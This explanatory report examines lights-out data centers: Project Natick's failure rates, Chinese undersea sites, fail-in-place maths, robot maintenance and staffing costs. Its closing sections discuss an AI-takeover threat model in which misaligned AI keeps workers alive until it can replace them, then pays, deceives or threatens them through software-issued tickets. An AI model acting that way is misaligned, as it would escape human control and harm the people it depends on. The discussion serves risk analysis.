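Other lights-out plans also kept some people on site. Steven Carlini of Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment maker, told companies to make their data centers as lights-out as possible but expected security staff to remain. He suggested hiring guards with basic mechanical skills who could swap parts while an expert guided them over video. This would reduce the number of skilled workers needed on site.

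Several companies promised to use robots instead of on-site staff. Around 2019, DCD found that the web host PayPerHost had said nothing more about its planned robotic data centers, and that LitBit, which wanted to automate maintenance with AI, had apparently disappeared.

TMGcore had a working demonstration that year. Its servers sat in a tank of cooling liquid, where a robot arm could lift out a broken one, put it in a storage enclosure beside the tank and fetch a spare. The spare plugged into power and fiber connections at the back as the robot lowered it into place, so the robot had no loose cables to handle. Someone would still have to restock the enclosure once the spares ran out. Data Center Frontier wrote that preparing a whole facility for this kind of robot was a much larger challenge and that the industry was not close to doing so.

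### Gartner's forecast for 2025

The research firm Gartner (2021) predicted that half of cloud data centers would use advanced robots with AI by 2025, and that this would make their operations 30% more efficient. There appears to be no public count of how many did. If "robots" means machines that do technicians' physical work, the forecast was almost certainly wrong. Meta, for example, began testing its cable-swapping robots only in June 2025.

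But Gartner used the word "robot" loosely. Its examples included industrial robots that destroy old drives (Google already had these), license plate checks in parking areas, and software that manages cloud computing. If a program that assigns work to servers counts as a robot, the forecast may have come true even if no technicians were replaced.

Data center executives were still cautious in the forecast's target year. "We're not there yet," Doug Adams, head of NTT Global Data Centers, told Monsanto in *Some cloud experts say lights-out data centers are a bright idea*. He said unattended sites had once been the norm, but data centers had since become so large and complex that leaving one empty around the clock "could be very dangerous." Part of the industry has therefore moved away from lights-out operation, even as its software has improved.

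### Project Natick

Microsoft's Project Natick is the best test so far of a data center that nobody can enter. It grew out of a 2013 paper by Sean James, a Microsoft employee who had served on a US Navy submarine. In 2015 the company ran computers in a small underwater vessel off the US Pacific coast for 105 days and showed that it could cool them there and operate them remotely.

On June 1, 2018, Microsoft and its contractors lowered a second, much larger vessel to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands, 36 meters down. It was a steel cylinder about the size of a shipping container. Microsoft says it held 12 racks with 864 servers and used 240 kW. Seawater flowed through heat exchangers at the back of the racks to cool them, and dry nitrogen replaced the air inside. Cables to the shore carried power and data.

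Microsoft designed the vessel to run for up to five years without maintenance. It raised the vessel on July 9, 2020, after 25 months and eight days in which nobody had touched the servers. For comparison, Microsoft ran the same tasks on 135 servers from the same batch in an ordinary data center on land, also without maintenance. The failure counts come from DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more*, and the yearly rates assume that both groups ran for the same time.

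| | Underwater | On land |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 855 | 135 |
| Failed | 6 | 8 |
| Share that failed | 0.7% | 5.9% |
| Failures per year | 0.3% | 2.8% |

By these counts, servers in the vessel failed at about one-eighth the rate of those on land, which matches Microsoft's published figure. The records differ slightly. The count of 855 is nine below Microsoft's total for the vessel, and TechRadar's 2020 article *Microsoft's deep sea experiment just revealed some very shocking server data* reported eight underwater failures instead of six, which would make the ratio about one-sixth.

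If both groups were equally reliable, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 tries. But there were only 14 failures in all, so the land servers' true failure rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 3 to 24 times higher.

### Why the underwater servers lasted longer

Microsoft thinks the two main reasons were that nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and that nobody was there to bump the components. The temperature was also steadier than in many data centers on land, and the gas was dry. These conditions changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

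The experiment is especially weak evidence for project leader Ben Cutler's argument, made before the results came in, that people who fix one problem are likely to cause another. Nobody repaired the control servers either, so mistakes in repairing them can't explain why they failed more often. At most, people working on other machines nearby could have disturbed them.

If nitrogen accounted for most of the difference, operators could use it on land. In Data Center Knowledge's *Why Microsoft Thinks Underwater Data Centers May Cost Less* (2018), Cutler said that nitrogen is cheap to produce and that it would be easy to fill a room with it. But technicians would need breathing equipment to enter, so repairs would be slower and more dangerous. Operators would probably use nitrogen only in halls that people rarely had to visit.

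Natick's servers were also very different from today's AI hardware. The whole vessel used less power than two of Meta's 140 kW Blackwell racks. The servers were second-hand, so they had probably passed the early period when new machines fail most often. They also worked largely independently, while the accelerators in a large training job have to work together.

### Why Microsoft stopped

Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that the project was no longer active. Noelle Walsh, the head of its data center division, told DCD that the experiment "worked" but that she was not building undersea data centers anywhere. She described the company's research as more focused than before and gave no single technical reason for ending the project.

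Mark Seymour, an engineer at Cadence Design Systems, said in ITPro's *Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial* that underwater equipment was less attractive to operate because companies can't update it as easily as on land. Raising or lowering the Orkney vessel took a full day and unusually calm seas, so Microsoft could not have done it for every failed server.

The plan was to replace all the servers at once, about every five years. Cutler expected this to save money, because suppliers would not have to stock spare parts for machines that Microsoft would never send back for repair. The argument was strongest if chips improved more slowly, as he expected. An AI company that wants each new generation of accelerators has more reason to keep its racks accessible.

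DCD also asked Walsh whether Natick's results could lead to data centers that had robots and no people. She said Microsoft was interested in robots mainly because some new servers would be very heavy. "We're also very cognizant that we need people," she added.

### China's underwater data centers

China has taken the idea further commercially. Xinhua's *World's first wind-powered commercial underwater data center project launched in Shanghai* (2025) reports that the company HiCloud has run computers more than 30 meters underwater off the island of Hainan since December 2022. *Data hubs advance digital economy* (Wang and Chen, 2025) says the plan calls for 100 modules in three phases. The first phase was finished in November 2023, and AI computers began running there in February 2025.

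HiCloud's general manager, Su Yang, told Xinhua in June 2025 that no servers had failed at the Hainan site and that it had needed no on-site maintenance. That would be better than Natick, where the failure rate was equivalent to three or four failures a year per 1,000 servers. Hainan may have had fewer servers for most of that time, or HiCloud may not count faults that software can work around. Su's statement is weak evidence of how long AI hardware can last without repair unless the number of servers and the definition of failure are known.

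HiCloud's newer site is about 10 kilometers off Shanghai, in the Lingang area. It started commercial operation in February 2026, and China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026) dates its official opening to May. The first phase has one undersea module and a capacity of 2.3 MW, according to *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai* (Zhang, 2026). The 24 MW capacity given in some reports is the planned size. As of June, work on the second phase had not begun.

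The first phase, now running, has enough power for about 16 of Meta's Blackwell racks. The Tom's Hardware article *China says 'world's first' offshore wind-powered underwater data center* reports that the site has nearly 2,000 servers, including some with GPUs. If all of them are in the first phase, they use little more than 1 kW each on average, far less than a typical server with eight modern GPUs.

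Workers can still reach some of the equipment at both sites. At Hainan, the power distribution, networking and monitoring equipment is in a station on the shore, according to China Daily's *Underwater data center in good condition*. At Lingang, the power equipment is on a steel platform above the water and the servers are in a 1,950-ton cabin below, so workers can service the electrical equipment without raising the servers. This arrangement greatly reduces maintenance costs, according to Caixin Global's *Beneath the Sea, China Tests the Future of AI Power* (2026).

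The servers themselves are much harder to reach. w.media's *Beneath the waves* (2025) explains that lifting the capsule would require a barge with a crane and, in some cases, a marine salvage team. Operators therefore depend on remote monitoring and spare equipment, and accept that some broken parts will stay in place.

### Leaving broken hardware in place

Cutler called Natick "a fail-in-place model." Failing in place means switching off broken hardware and leaving it there unrepaired. Whether this works for AI depends on how many accelerators have to work together.

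Suppose 9% of a site's accelerators fail in a year, the rate from Meta's Llama 3 job, and nobody repairs them. The other 91% still work. But if failures are independent, the chance that all 72 accelerators in a rack-scale system still work is:

0.91⁷² ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%

The example site with 100,000 accelerators would have about 1,389 such racks, and only one or two would be intact. The average rack would have lost between six and seven accelerators.

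The table repeats the calculation with lower failure rates. Meta's newer job had a rate of about 3%, and records from Lablup's cluster suggest that about 1% of GPUs a year need replacing.

| Accelerators lost each year | Still working after one year | Servers with all 8 working | Racks with all 72 working | Still working after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 91% | 47% | 0.1% | 62% |
| 3% | 97% | 78% | 11% | 86% |
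| 1% | 99% | 92% | 48% | 95% |

The 9% rate is probably too high, because software can fix many GPU faults with a reset. The 1% rate may be too low, because a sealed site also loses any accelerator that a technician could have saved by reseating it. Failures tend to cluster in a few bad machines, which would leave more of the other racks intact.

Spare accelerators make a large difference. If a job needs only 64 of the 72 accelerators in each rack, the other eight can replace those that fail. Even at the 9% rate, about 80% of racks would still have 64 working accelerators after a year. If the job needs only 60, about 99% of racks would have enough. However, the operator has to buy accelerators that sit idle until others fail.

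Software can reduce the waste by accepting groups of different sizes, so that a rack with 67 working accelerators does slightly less work instead of none. Meta's newer training software already lets the rest of a job continue when one group of GPUs fails. The gain is smaller if the software has to drop a whole tray when one accelerator fails. With four accelerators per tray and a 9% failure rate, only about 12 of a rack's 18 trays would be intact after a year, leaving about 49 usable accelerators.

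Spares become expensive over a longer period. To have 100,000 working accelerators after five years, an operator would have to start with about 160,000 at the 9% rate, but only 105,000 at the 1% rate.

Cost is the main reason to keep repairing AI hardware. Assuming an accelerator costs $30,000, losing 1% of them in a year would leave $30 million of equipment idle at the example site. By the earlier estimate, about 10 technicians could handle all the site's accelerator failures. They would still need spare parts, some under warranty, but their wages would be small compared with the value of the hardware they returned to use. Leaving failed hardware in place makes more sense for cheap servers, or at a site where each visit is very expensive.

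### What would stop an empty hall first

An operator can leave an accelerator broken because thousands of others do the same job. A site has far fewer pumps and transformers, and each serves many racks. A failure in the building systems would therefore probably stop an unattended hall long before it ran out of working chips.

The power supply, the leading cause of serious outages at sites with staff, is the system most likely to fail first. A grid failure would cause an outage if a transfer switch stuck or a generator didn't start. Even if the backup equipment worked, a typical site at full load would run out of diesel within about two days.

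If the grid kept supplying power, cooling would probably fail next, because coolant filters and cooling towers need maintenance more often than breakers and transformers do. Spare pumps would delay this failure but not prevent it.

HiCloud's designs in China put servers where people can hardly reach them but keep the power equipment on the shore or on a platform. Natick also depended on people on land. Microsoft engineer Spencer Fowers said it ran well on a grid that most data center operators would consider unreliable, but workers in Orkney still had to maintain that grid.

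### Do fewer people mean fewer mistakes?

Supporters of lights-out data centers argue that removing people also removes their errors. They can point to Uptime's 2026 survey, in which nearly all respondents said human error had contributed to their serious outages, most often because staff didn't follow procedures. Donnellan and colleagues report that in 2025, 87% of 98 operators with a recent impactful outage thought better management, processes or configuration could have prevented it, up from 80% a year earlier.

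But some of these mistakes could still happen in a data center with no staff on site. Installers can connect equipment wrongly before the site is left unstaffed, and remote operators can send a bad command. Faulty configuration and poorly managed changes were the most common cause of major network outages in 2026, named by 41% of respondents. Many of those errors can be made remotely. Some respondents also said that having too few staff had contributed to outages involving human error.

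The surveys also leave out the outages that people prevent. If an engineer hears a failing pump and switches to the spare, there is no outage to report. So even a perfect record of human mistakes would not show whether a site is safer without people. Finding out would require comparing similar sites with and without staff. Natick is the closest to such a comparison, but its control group provided data on how long servers lasted without repairs, not on how well people kept a building running.

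Operators credit both people and machines for improved reliability. In Uptime's survey, 53% of respondents named monitoring and analysis tools among the investments that had done most to improve reliability over the past three years, 47% named training and staffing, and 36% named automation and controls. These are the opinions of people who have had to choose between such investments. The share of operators with an impactful outage in the previous three years fell from 74% in 2020 to 50% in 2025, while nearly all large sites kept their staff.

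People are hardest to replace during an outage. Workers ended the CyrusOne cooling failure, which other workers had caused. Better controls might have prevented it, but they can't fix a burst pipe or a burned-out switchboard. Donnellan and colleagues find that a growing share of publicly reported outages last more than 48 hours, partly because damaged fiber cables outside the data center need physical repair.

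The case for automation is therefore strongest for routine switching, where a machine can follow the same procedure every time, and much weaker for removing repair staff from the site.

### Reduced crews in 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic was an unplanned test of running data centers with fewer people. At QTS, a large colocation company, logins to the remote management system rose 30% in the first three weeks of restrictions, and users spent twice as long on it. Customers could still visit but mostly stayed away, and DCD reports that the sites kept operating with much less intervention.

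The test was limited because the people who stayed away were mostly customers. QTS had its own staff to look after the buildings, and the US government classed data center engineers and security staff as essential workers who could keep working on site. The experience shows that many visits by customers' engineers were unnecessary, but not that a large site could have managed without its permanent crew.

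A few months of lighter staffing would also reveal little about maintenance, because an operator can postpone an annual breaker test or a filter change for a while without visible effect. Natick, which nobody could visit even before the pandemic, kept running through its first months. In March 2020, Microsoft reassigned Natick's servers to COVID-19 research without sending anyone to Orkney.

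## What it would take to remove the last workers

Even the underwater data centers relied on workers on shore. To remove every worker from a large AI campus, a company would need robots that can do almost every repair, including those needed only once a year, and a way to repair the robots themselves.

### The repairs that robots leave over

The example site with 100,000 accelerators would have about 25 accelerator failures and perhaps 32 flapping links a day. Disks, fans, power supplies and other parts could bring the total to 100 repairs a day. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time would leave one repair a day for a person.

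| Robot's success rate | Repairs left for people |
|---|---|
| 83% (Microsoft's reseating robot in its 2024 trials) | 17 a day |
| 99% | 1 a day |
| 99.9% | 1 every 10 days |
| 99.99% | 1 every 100 days |

If each repair takes two hours, 100 repairs a day require 200 hours of work, enough for about 41 full-time employees. If robots completed 99% of them, people would have two hours of work left each day. But if the remaining repair can't wait, the site needs a technician present at all times, which takes about five employees. The repair staff would then shrink by 88%, not 99%. The remaining repairs would probably take longer than average, because a robot has already failed at them.

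Some of the repairs still left to people can wait, because software routes work around a dead accelerator or an intermittent network link. A technician could fix a week's worth of these faults in one visit. A leaking coolant hose or a transfer switch that sticks during a grid failure is more urgent. Whether someone has to stay nearby therefore depends mostly on rare and varied jobs in the cooling and electrical systems, where robots have made the least progress.

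Rare jobs are also the hardest to test robots on. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, an August 2026 paper by Slava Turyshev of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, includes the standard calculation. If a robot completes n independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that a robot succeeds at least 99.9% of the time therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. A robot that reseats 25 parts a day could finish that many trials in four months. For a job that comes up ten times a year at each site, the trials would take 300 years at one site, or three years if 100 sites with similar equipment pooled their records.

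Remote control could remove the last workers from the building without eliminating their jobs, provided that a robot at the site was physically able to do the work. Turyshev would let robots make standard replacements on their own but have people steer them through unfamiliar mechanical work, and considers it speculative that robots could route loose cables by themselves.

### Small machines or humanoids?

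Microsoft's researchers want many small robots, each built for a few tasks. *Self-maintaining [networked] systems* (Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues, 2024) found that small units with shared parts each cost less than a single large robot such as a humanoid. They are easier to repair, and a company can add them a few at a time. Some can work high on a rack or in positions awkward for a person or a humanoid.

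Turyshev reaches a similar conclusion for data centers in space. A fixed mechanism, much like a tape library, would swap computing modules, the most frequent job. Mounted arms would replace power and cooling parts, robots on rails would carry spares, and a few general-purpose machines would handle exceptions. Turyshev sees no reason to give a robot a human shape unless it has to work on equipment designed for people.

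Nearly all the equipment in a ground-based data center is designed for people to use. It has door handles, ladders, valve wheels and hose clamps, and the staff work with ordinary tools. A humanoid robot could in principle use them all without any changes to the building. It could also do many different jobs, which would help justify its cost. A machine that only changed coolant filters would save too little labor to pay for itself, but a robot that could also drain a cooling tower might.

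Several companies made plans for humanoids in 2026, but the published results are modest:

- **Hyperscale Data** owns a 30 MW data center in a 1972 industrial building in Michigan. ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД* (2026) reports that it planned to buy 143 humanoids for $13.4 million, or about $94,000 each. The first 30 were to go to a laboratory on the site, where they would mainly collect data and help train AI models. Helping to run the facility was also on the list.
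- **Foxconn** planned to put fewer than 10 humanoids on a line in Houston that assembles Nvidia GB300 servers, according to Instrumental's *Foxconn’s Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says*. The robots it demonstrated had wheels instead of legs. They moved parts, fastened screws and handled materials.
- **Xiaomi** had two humanoids fit nuts in its Beijing car factory for three hours in March. They succeeded 90.2% of the time, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker*. At one cycle every 76 seconds, that is a failure about every 13 minutes.
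- **GXO**, a logistics company, agreed in November to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids in warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026)).

None of the four examples shows a humanoid robot repairing a data center. Only Xiaomi's has a measured result, which came from a single repeated task in a factory the company controls. GXO's plan is the largest, but it is only an agreement, and warehouse work is more like the work at a data center's loading dock than the work in its server halls.

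Special-purpose machines are ahead on the frequent jobs. Tape robots have worked for decades, and Microsoft has shown a robot removing and replacing every connector on a modern switch. There isn't much evidence for either special-purpose or general-purpose robots on the rare jobs. A company that wanted to run a building without workers inside would probably use both types, with humanoids or other general-purpose robots doing whatever the specialized machines can't.

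### Who repairs the robots?

Every robot is another machine that can break. At Meta and Watney, technicians maintain the robots, so the repair work stays on site but shifts to different equipment. Turyshev has worked out in more detail how robots might maintain one another, because sending a technician into orbit is so expensive.

The proposed data center has ten satellites of 100 kW each and one spare. They hold about 200 computing modules that a robot can pull out and replace. Each year the data center would need about 70 unplanned repairs and 323 to 349 planned replacements, mostly to swap working parts for newer ones. The work would take 560 to 700 robot-hours, which is a fifth of one robot's available time, but the design calls for at least three or four robots so that a single breakdown doesn't halt maintenance.

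Turyshev assumes 12 major robot parts, each with a 10% chance of failing in a year, which gives only about one failure a year. But fixing a robot would take 8 to 20 hours, compared with 1 to 1.5 hours for a computing module, so robots would spend 11% to 14% of their unplanned repair time on other robots.

When a robot fails, the cluster would work down a list of fallbacks:

1. Rails, winches and tow points that still work without power, so that another machine can move the broken robot.
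2. Standard replacement joints, cameras, controllers, cables and grippers.
3. Fixed arms whose working areas overlap.
4. Mobile robots that bring parts to the fixed arms, and fixed arms that can repair the mobile robots.
5. At least one complete spare robot, or the modules to build one, in each service area.
6. A visiting spacecraft that can replace the whole set of robots.
7. People, if everything else has failed.

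Much of this would work on the ground. A rack could have a rail for towing a stalled robot out of the aisle, and two arms could share a row. The sixth step might be to truck in a new set of robots.

Turyshev also calculates the chance that enough robots are working at any moment. If each of n robots works a fraction a of the time, and the site needs at least k of them, the chance is:

A = Σ C(n, j) × aʲ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

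Here j is the number of working robots, and C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j robots out of n. Suppose a site has four robots, each available 95% of the time, and needs at least two. It has too few when none or only one is working. The probability that none works is 0.05⁴, or about 0.000006, and the probability that exactly one works is 4 × 0.95 × 0.05³, or 0.000475. Subtracting both from 1 gives 0.9995, so the site has enough robots 99.95% of the time and too few for about four hours a year.

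The formula treats each breakdown as independent, which Turyshev warns is optimistic. All four robots may run the same software, draw power from the same supply, travel on the same rails or share a tool store. Suppose a shared fault stops all of them 1% of the time. The chance of having enough working robots then falls to about 98.95%, which leaves the site short for about 92 hours a year. Buying a fifth robot of the same kind would hardly help. Turyshev recommends different designs and mechanical fallbacks that need no power, in addition to spares.

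A bad software update could easily cause such a fault, possibly when the site most needs its robots. A power failure that stops the chillers could also leave the robots unable to charge.

Even in this design, Turyshev leaves people to handle stuck robots, bent latches, hard-to-find leaks, first-time upgrades and failures that match no known pattern. The central estimate is about 35 hours of human work per megawatt each year, mostly in planned visits. At a gigawatt, that would occupy 20 to 25 technicians. By the usual rule of thumb, a ground campus of the same size would have 1,000 to 2,000 workers, though that number includes guards and other staff whom Turyshev doesn't count.

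These are design assumptions, since nobody has run a data center of this kind. Turyshev notes that robots in space have done modest numbers of repairs, and that nobody has yet demonstrated that they can do hundreds a year or repair a disabled robot.

### Wages and idle accelerators

A company will remove workers only if it benefits from it. The Wallstreetcn article on the Ashburn site puts starting pay at $66,000 a year, or about $37 an hour assuming 1,800 hours of work a year. At that rate, a two-hour repair costs $73 in wages, before benefits and overhead.

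The cost of an idle accelerator is less certain. At the $30,000 price assumed earlier, an accelerator that lasts five years costs about $16 a day. The revenue lost while it is idle is probably higher. Turyshev assumes that a megawatt of computing is worth $25 million to $150 million a year. The table uses the low end of that range, with 72 accelerators in a 140 kW rack.

| Equipment idle for one day | Purchase cost | Value of lost computing |
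|---|---|---|
| One compute tray (4 accelerators) | $66 | $530 |
| A whole rack (72 accelerators) | $1,200 | $9,600 |

If 25 failures a day each idled one tray for a day, the site would lose about $4.9 million of computing a year. If each idled a whole rack, it would lose $88 million. The 10 technicians who handle the repairs would together earn $660,000 a year, so a robot that only eliminated their jobs could save at most that much. A robot that shortened the wait for repairs could save several times more. With spare accelerators, the operator would lose only the cost of the idle hardware, which would be about $600,000 a year if each failure idled one tray. That is close to the technicians' pay.

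Doubling the technicians would also shorten the wait and would cost the operator another $660,000. The robot becomes more attractive if the operator can't find technicians to hire.

The case for removing the last few people is much weaker. One round-the-clock post costs about $330,000 a year in pay at the same $66,000 salary. At $25 million per megawatt-year, the example site's 194 MW of computing is worth about $550,000 an hour, so the post would cover its cost if the person in it shortened one full outage by 36 minutes a year. If the computing is valued only at the purchase price of the accelerators, the break-even is just under five hours. A skilled electrician earns more, but even at twice the pay, the post would cost little compared with the outage losses it could prevent.

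This favors automating most repairs and keeping a small crew. Small sites have less computing to protect, which is why EdgeConneX could not afford permanent staff. In orbit, Turyshev's central estimate for supporting a permanent crew is $800 million a year, and a crew would pay for itself only above about 530 MW. Companies therefore have the strongest reason to build unstaffed data centers in places where keeping staff is expensive.

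### An empty building still depends on people

A site with no staff can still depend on the work of many people elsewhere. Turyshev's cluster would have nobody on board, but it would need 5 to 9 metric tons of parts from Earth per megawatt each year. The table shows roughly how long a data center on the ground could last if each supply stopped.

| Supply | How long a site could last | What people do elsewhere |
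|---|---|---|
| Grid electricity | Minutes on batteries, then on generators | Run power plants and repair lines |
| Diesel | One or two days at full load | Refine the fuel and drive the tankers |
| Spare parts | Months, if the operator stocks up | Make the parts and ship them |
| New accelerators | Years, with fewer working each year | Mine the materials and run the chip factories |

On-site power could make the first two supplies last longer. Solar panels and batteries, for example, need no fuel, but robots would have to clean and repair the panels, and factories would eventually have to make replacements. Most accelerators would still work after several years, but making new ones requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world.

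Fully automating repairs, level 4 on the Microsoft researchers' scale, would still leave an AI company dependent on miners, chip engineers, truck drivers and utility crews. To do without them, the company would need AI systems to run that whole supply chain.

### When could AI do without people altogether?

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, calls this self-sufficient AI. Cotra defines it as a population of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots they need, that could keep making more copies of itself if every human died. AI systems able to do all the necessary work could still fall short of this definition. If people were still maintaining the power plants when they died, the systems might not be able to build robots quickly enough to replace them, though Cotra allows that they might find another solution.

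In early 2026, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI could exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10% to 20%. The two debated the question in an interview, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*

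They disagree first about what limits robots. Cotra points out that factories already make thousands of humanoids, perhaps tens of thousands, and thinks these robots are not very useful mainly because the AI controlling them is not good enough. If so, better AI could make existing bodies useful almost immediately. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just the right force, and a human body can work for decades. A robot that must return to the factory every week because an elbow motor wears out is not a practical replacement for a worker, however good its software.

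Lee also thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to the hundreds of millions of robots required. He points to self-driving cars and sidewalk delivery robots, which both spread more slowly than he had expected. He recalls that Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly about ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Cotra replies that once people agree a robot is good enough, its production could double every year, as happened with other technologies.

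The third dispute is about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists know which settings keep a particular machine working. Cotra argues that AI might not face the same delay, because companies will have trained it on those jobs for profit and a capable enough AI could learn the rest by reading and experimenting. She also suggests that highly intelligent AI could do without most conventional robots by inventing tiny machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks those machines might take decades to develop.

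Data centers offer evidence for both. Software has taken over much of the diagnosis, while people still do most of the physical repairs. The 2026 robot trials are consistent with Lee's doubts about present hardware, but they are a poor guide to how fast that hardware will improve once better AI controls it.

Cotra also assumes that AI companies and their suppliers will automate within a couple of years of having the necessary capabilities. That seems likely for frequent repairs. But the wage comparison shows that automating the last few posts would save little, so companies might keep people in them for years after they could technically do without them. A shortage of workers could still lead companies to automate sooner, especially if they were trying to build more sites than they could staff.

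Cotra and Lee largely agree on watching how many humanoid robots companies make over the next few years, and how good, cheap and durable those robots are. Lee treats humanoids as the main warning sign because he expects specialized robots to do 95% to 99% of many jobs and leave the rest to a person. Cotra would also count automation by specialized machines as a warning sign.

### People with earpieces

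Before AI can do without people, it might need them only for manual work. Cotra asked Lee about a world in which a thousand people without special skills wore cameras and earpieces, and AI told them what to do. Lee agreed that AI could run a society this way, if people were willing, a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost. He hoped people would not put up with it.

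Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people would still be needed. Cotra finds it plausible that millions of robots would do most of the work and only thousands of people would do the rest. Lee thinks it would take far more people, perhaps tens of millions, because the leftover jobs are spread out. If a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, someone has to be at that mine. The same is true of logging, repairing cables on poles and crawling under buildings to connect fiber.

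Data centers already use "remote hands" technicians, who follow instructions from people off site. If an AI that understood the equipment gave the instructions, an operator could replace some experienced technicians with people who need less training. This would work best for simple jobs such as reseating a part. An electrician isolating switchgear needs practice and judgment, because a mistake can kill before anyone can give a warning through an earpiece.

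Lee's point about distance applies to data centers too. If a large site needs 100 repairs a day and automation completes 99% of them, one repair a day is left for a person. A hundred such sites would need only 100 human repairs a day, but one technician could not drive to them all.

### Does dependence on people make AI safer?

Cotra is interested in self-sufficiency because of the risk that AI systems with harmful goals might kill everyone. An AI that did so while it still needed people would soon lose its power supply and hardware, so it would have a reason to keep people alive until it could replace them. On this argument, the technicians, line workers and fuel drivers who keep data centers running offer some protection against extinction.

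The need for human workers restrains only an AI that wants to keep running and plans far enough ahead to see that it needs maintenance. It would not restrain a system that pursued a short-term goal, misjudged how long its hardware would last or helped a person who wanted to cause a disaster. It also does less to prevent harms that leave enough workers alive to maintain the hardware.

The protection also might not last. Cotra told 80,000 Hours, a podcast, that AI systems better than any human expert at computer-based work will probably exist in the early 2030s. They could then use human labor to build robots, and within a year or two the robots might be making chips, repairing the factories and gathering raw materials. Lee would expect this to take much longer. But even on his view, an AI that needed people could work toward no longer needing them, and people would be helping it, most of them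 for ordinary reasons such as wages and company orders.

The other weakness is that an AI can need people's labor without being under their control. Employers depend on their workers and still direct them. Cotra thinks AI systems could take over and hold power while people continued to do essential physical tasks. The systems might pay, deceive or threaten the workers. Deception could be especially easy in a data center, because a technician who receives a ticket from software usually has no way to tell whether a person approved the work.

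Workers could act as a check only if they knew something was wrong and enough of them refused to work. That is more plausible when AI depends on tens of millions of people, Cotra's guess for today, than when it depends on a few thousand. The danger would therefore grow well before the last worker left. Cotra argues that with only thousands or hundreds of essential workers, a small group, coerced or willing, could be enough to keep the machines running.

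For this reason, Cotra wants researchers to map the whole supply chain, estimate how many people AI systems need, and track how that number falls. She expects a period when robots do most of the work, people still do a few tasks, and nobody is sure whether those people are essential. She also argues that developers should not wait for self-sufficient AI before adopting safety measures.
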